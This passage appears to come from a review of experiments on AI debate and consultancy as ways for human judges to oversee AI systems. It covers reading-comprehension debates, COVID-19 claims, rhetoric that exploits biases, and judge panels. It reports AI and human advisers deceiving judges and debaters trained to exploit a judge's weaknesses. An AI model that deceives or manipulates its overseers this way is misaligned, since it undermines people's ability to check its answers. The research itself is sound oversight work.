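4. In a further round, one debater replies and then the other. The judge sees both replies together, because debaters defending a wrong answer often take longer to write and the delay could give them away.
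5. When the judge ends the debate, the latest probabilities become the verdict.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who assigns the correct answer 90% scores about −0.15, one who assigns it 50% scores −1, and one who assigns it 5% scores −4.3. Being confidently wrong therefore lowers the score much more than prolonging the debate by a round.

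In consultancy, the researchers randomly assign a consultant one of the two answers to argue for, and the judge questions the consultant for as many rounds as the judge finds useful. The consultant can write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for training on human approval, in which the consultant argues as hard for a wrong answer as for a right one.

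A debate about one QuALITY story shows what an opponent adds. In the story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. Both answers mention delivering the passengers unharmed, but the wrong one says they are going to bounty hunters. The debater defending that answer quotes the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased by damaged captives, and says this is typical of bounty hunters. The opponent quotes another line, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you", and points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can't check this without the story, but the first debater would surely have quoted a mention if there were one. In a consultancy, nobody would have raised the point unless the judge thought to ask.

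### Hidden texts and genuine quotations

That example comes from an earlier experiment in which debate did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could look at the story but had at most five minutes to reach each verdict. Freelance writers had prepared an argument for each answer and a counter-argument to each. The 16 judges, chosen as the better half of a larger group, always saw quotations picked to support each answer, and on some questions they also saw the arguments.

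Judges were right on 74.8% of questions without the arguments and on 72.2% after reading both the arguments and the counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. They declined to answer about 7% of the time. There was also no difference between the conditions when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure. Judges saw the quotations in both conditions, so the experiment measured only what arguments add to quoted evidence, and they appeared to add nothing. The same researchers had already found that the quotations improved accuracy.

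Debate worked better when the judge could not read the story. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, for chance-corrected scores of 0.68 and 0.48. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

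The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.04, but it was calculated as if the sessions were independent, and some shared a story or a question. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates. The judges had more practice by then, so any effect of practice should have favored consultancy.

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of misjudged debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The debate percentages are rough because only about two dozen debates were misjudged.

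When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. Human judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant (87%) than a right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose. It was also a weak opponent, since 35% of the text it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate.

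In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters. They used a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, generated 16 versions of each speech, and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Each session had three rounds, with 150 words per speech for debaters and 300 for consultants. Software checked every quotation against the story, and judges were to trust only those that matched. The 21 human judges came from a group of 30, whom the researchers had screened for agreement with one another and for good explanations. The judges answered 47 two-option questions.

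| What the judge had | Human judges | Chance-corrected score | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 0.20 | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 0.56 | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 0.76 | 76% |

The human judges' accuracy was close to 89%, the score of people who read the whole text and answered a wider set of hard QuALITY questions. Judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

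Judges in the 60% condition had no story and no quotations, so the 28-point gain over no help includes everything that the debate taught people about the plot. The gain shows that debate can convey a document's contents to someone who can't read it, but not that debate helps someone who has the document, as the judges did in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

Khan and colleagues used an AI judge to test how much the quotations mattered. Accuracy fell when debaters could use only their own words, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest when debaters could use only quotations. The researchers point out that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story and the judge could not detect it. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, raters also clearly benefited from search results with quotations but not from the AI's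 reasoning.

Questions about a hidden story also suit debate unusually well. Both debaters have the full text, a few sentences from it often settle the question, and a judge can understand those sentences as well as the debaters can. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. Both research groups used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the answer was clear to anyone who had the text. A dispute over a medical diagnosis or an advanced proof may have no short passage to settle it for a lay judge.

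### Judges who already hold a belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which judges already had opinions, unlike an unfamiliar science-fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Judges gave a verdict, exchanged messages for three rounds with two GPT-4o advisers (a debate) or one (a consultancy), and then gave a final verdict. The advisers could cite sources that the researchers supplied. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes.

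| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges with mainstream views scored near chance after consultancy, at 0.12 on a chance-corrected scale, and 0.42 after debate. For sceptics, the 4.7-point difference between the two methods was not significant.

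In the published breakdown of the consultancies, judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% when the consultant defended a falsehood. The consultants therefore moved judges about as far toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. Judges with mainstream views ended up agreeing with 71% of the consultants who were wrong, compared with 53% for sceptics, which explains why the mainstream group was harmed more.

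Debate made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did, but only slightly more accurate than always saying 50%. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked ten scientific and technical topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. They analysed responses from 507 participants in five conditions. In the main test of debate, 92 of the participants each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

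The participants first said what they believed about a general fact, for example whether anyone has developed an aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, once before the debate and again after it. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

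| General belief at the start | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The starting figure of 41.3% is below chance because the researchers balanced the group between true and false beliefs, removing some responses at random when one side was too large. The 16-point gain also depends on that balance. If 90% of the group had started with the true belief, and people with each starting belief had improved as much as they did in the experiment, the gain would have been about ten points.

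The final accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 0.15, which is still near chance. With 92 people, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The rise is better established (p = 0.028), since 19 people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it.

Part of this rise could have come from doubt alone. People with a false belief who became unsure and guessed would have moved from 20% accuracy towards 50% without recognizing the truth. But doubt would also have pulled people with a true belief down towards 50%, and their accuracy rose slightly, so the debate probably conveyed some information. That increase was only four people, however.

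Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Final accuracy differed by nine points between debate and consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy does.

The judges could check little of what was said in these debates, because no software confirmed the debaters' facts and the instructions ruled out looking anything up. In one debate, the side arguing that the United States had banned supersonic flights cited the start of Concorde's passenger service in 1976, and the other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Judges who had heard of Concorde could settle this point, but the others had to decide whom to believe.

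### Panels of judges

A panel might do better than individual judges who remain near chance after a debate. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, whose members never met. The majority verdict was right in 62.5% of panels after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, the verdict was right in 65.3% of panels, up from 45.8%. The 65.3% accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points and corresponds to a chance-corrected score of 0.31.

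Voting added little to these figures. Across two of the same experiments, individuals scored 61.3% after the debate. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time, so people who read the same debate probably tended to make the same mistakes.

Giving more weight to confident judges helps only if they are more accurate. They were in this experiment, where people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. They were also more accurate in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges with that level of confidence gave 65% of the verdicts and were right 94% of the time.

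Discussion did not help. In one condition, small groups chatted online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When individual participants discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

Panels of AI judges may benefit more from discussion when the judges differ from one another. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that used different models, but fell slightly in panels of copies of one model. The judges in the varied panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

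### Rhetoric and speaking order

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent can answer it. They generated debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect readers most often blamed. Both sides had the full story and were told not to invent facts. Each side presented some of the facts, made its case, and then rebutted the other's. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the story, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

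In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They built the case around facts stated at the start (anchoring), used a logical fallacy, added professional-sounding jargon, or made the speech longer. They altered the truthful side in some debates and the other side in the rest.

These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant by itself, so it is unclear which technique works.

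Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model shifted towards the altered side and none shifted away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already known to sway some AI judges, and the same techniques would probably have a smaller effect in unscreened debates. But training a model to win debates also selects for whatever sways the judge, and does so far more thoroughly than this screening.

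The judges' overall accuracy is more discouraging than the effect of the rhetoric. Across the published groups combined, judges were right about 52% of the time, a chance-corrected score of roughly 0.03. The 72 people who read unaltered debates did no better, at about 51%. By design, the rhetoric helped the truthful side as often as it hurt it, so it could not have lowered the average much. The study had no consultancy or unaided group, so we can't tell whether debate was better or worse than the alternatives. The researchers had also picked the most tempting innocent suspect as the rival.

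Accuracy was 63% when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also exist because some stories are harder. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% on the second. The six AI models were right in five of 12 verdicts on the first pair's unaltered debates and eight of 12 on the second's, so the second pair was not harder for them. But AI judges have their own order biases. Only an experiment that runs the same story in both orders could separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

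This uncertainty does not affect the 8.6-point result, because the researchers altered each side of every story equally often.

Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Weighting votes by confidence, which worked best for Carro and colleagues, would not have helped here. A simple majority vote would have lowered accuracy on the hardest story. If each judge is right 29% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a three-judge panel is right about 20% of the time.

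Spotting the rhetoric gave judges limited protection. Afterwards, 30% of them correctly identified which side had been altered. These judges were less likely than the others to have chosen that side (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at naming the culprit. People who were familiar with a technique fell for it as often as those who weren't.

Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 46% for other judges. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right. Many of the others focused on a colonel's baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace, and overlooked heel marks in the carpet. But physical evidence rarely came up in the two stories that judges found hardest, and relying on it gave no advantage in the easiest one, so telling judges to look for it might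 do little.

### When debate beats the alternatives

In the table, scores were high where judges saw verified quotations and low where they had nothing to check. But the studies used different questions and judges, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The figures for Parrish and colleagues leave out questions that judges declined to answer.

| Study | What judges could check | Without help | Consultancy | Debate | Chance-corrected score, debate |
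|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | The story, for five minutes, and quotations | 81% | Not tested | 78% | 0.55 |
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | Verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 0.68 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | Verified quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources cited by the AI | 63% | 60% | 70% | 0.40 |
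| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | 41% | 49% | 58% | 0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues, unaltered debates | Nothing | Not tested | Not tested | 51% | 0.03 |

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges scored 84% with consultants who were right and 37% with those who were wrong. If consultants are right a share *m* of the time and judges respond to them in the same way, accuracy is

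0.84 × *m* + 0.37 × (1 − *m*).

When *m* is about 0.70, this equals the 70% that judges scored after debates. In the study by Michael and colleagues, which used human arguers, the two are equal when *m* is about 0.86. An ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time would therefore leave judges more accurate than debate did in either experiment. Debate is most useful where an adviser is often wrong, or where nobody knows how often it is wrong.

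Whether debate improves on no help depends on whether the debaters can give judges something they lack. Debate brought large gains when it was the judges' only access to a story, but none when they could read the story and its key passages themselves. In the fact-checking study by Google DeepMind, where raters could search the web, those who read two AI reports with opposite verdicts scored slightly lower than unaided raters. Experiments with AI judges fit this pattern. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues write that when debaters have no hidden information, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

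*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate as a contest of persuasion works only with a highly capable judge. It proposes that AI systems instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This would make debate more like the kinds of help that worked best elsewhere, such as quotations that a rater can look up or a test input that makes a faulty program fail.

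It is unclear whether debate would still help judges if the debaters were highly skilled at persuasion. Khan and colleagues found an encouraging trend. An AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but it fell as consultants became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, although the differences were within the margin of error.

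In both of those comparisons, the two sides of a debate were about equally skilled. Liu and colleagues gave one side a rhetorical advantage, and the verdicts favored that side. Training two copies of the same model against each other should keep their skills roughly equal, but it could teach both to use tricks that distract the judge from the evidence. Khan and colleagues' debaters also came from models trained to be honest. These debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment may have overstated how hard it is to lie.

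Experiments that train AI debaters against AI judges have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that in one study, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training made models less likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses than ordinary training with an AI judge did. They report that in another group's study, accuracy improved but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. None of the experiments with human judges used debaters trained at length to persuade those judges.
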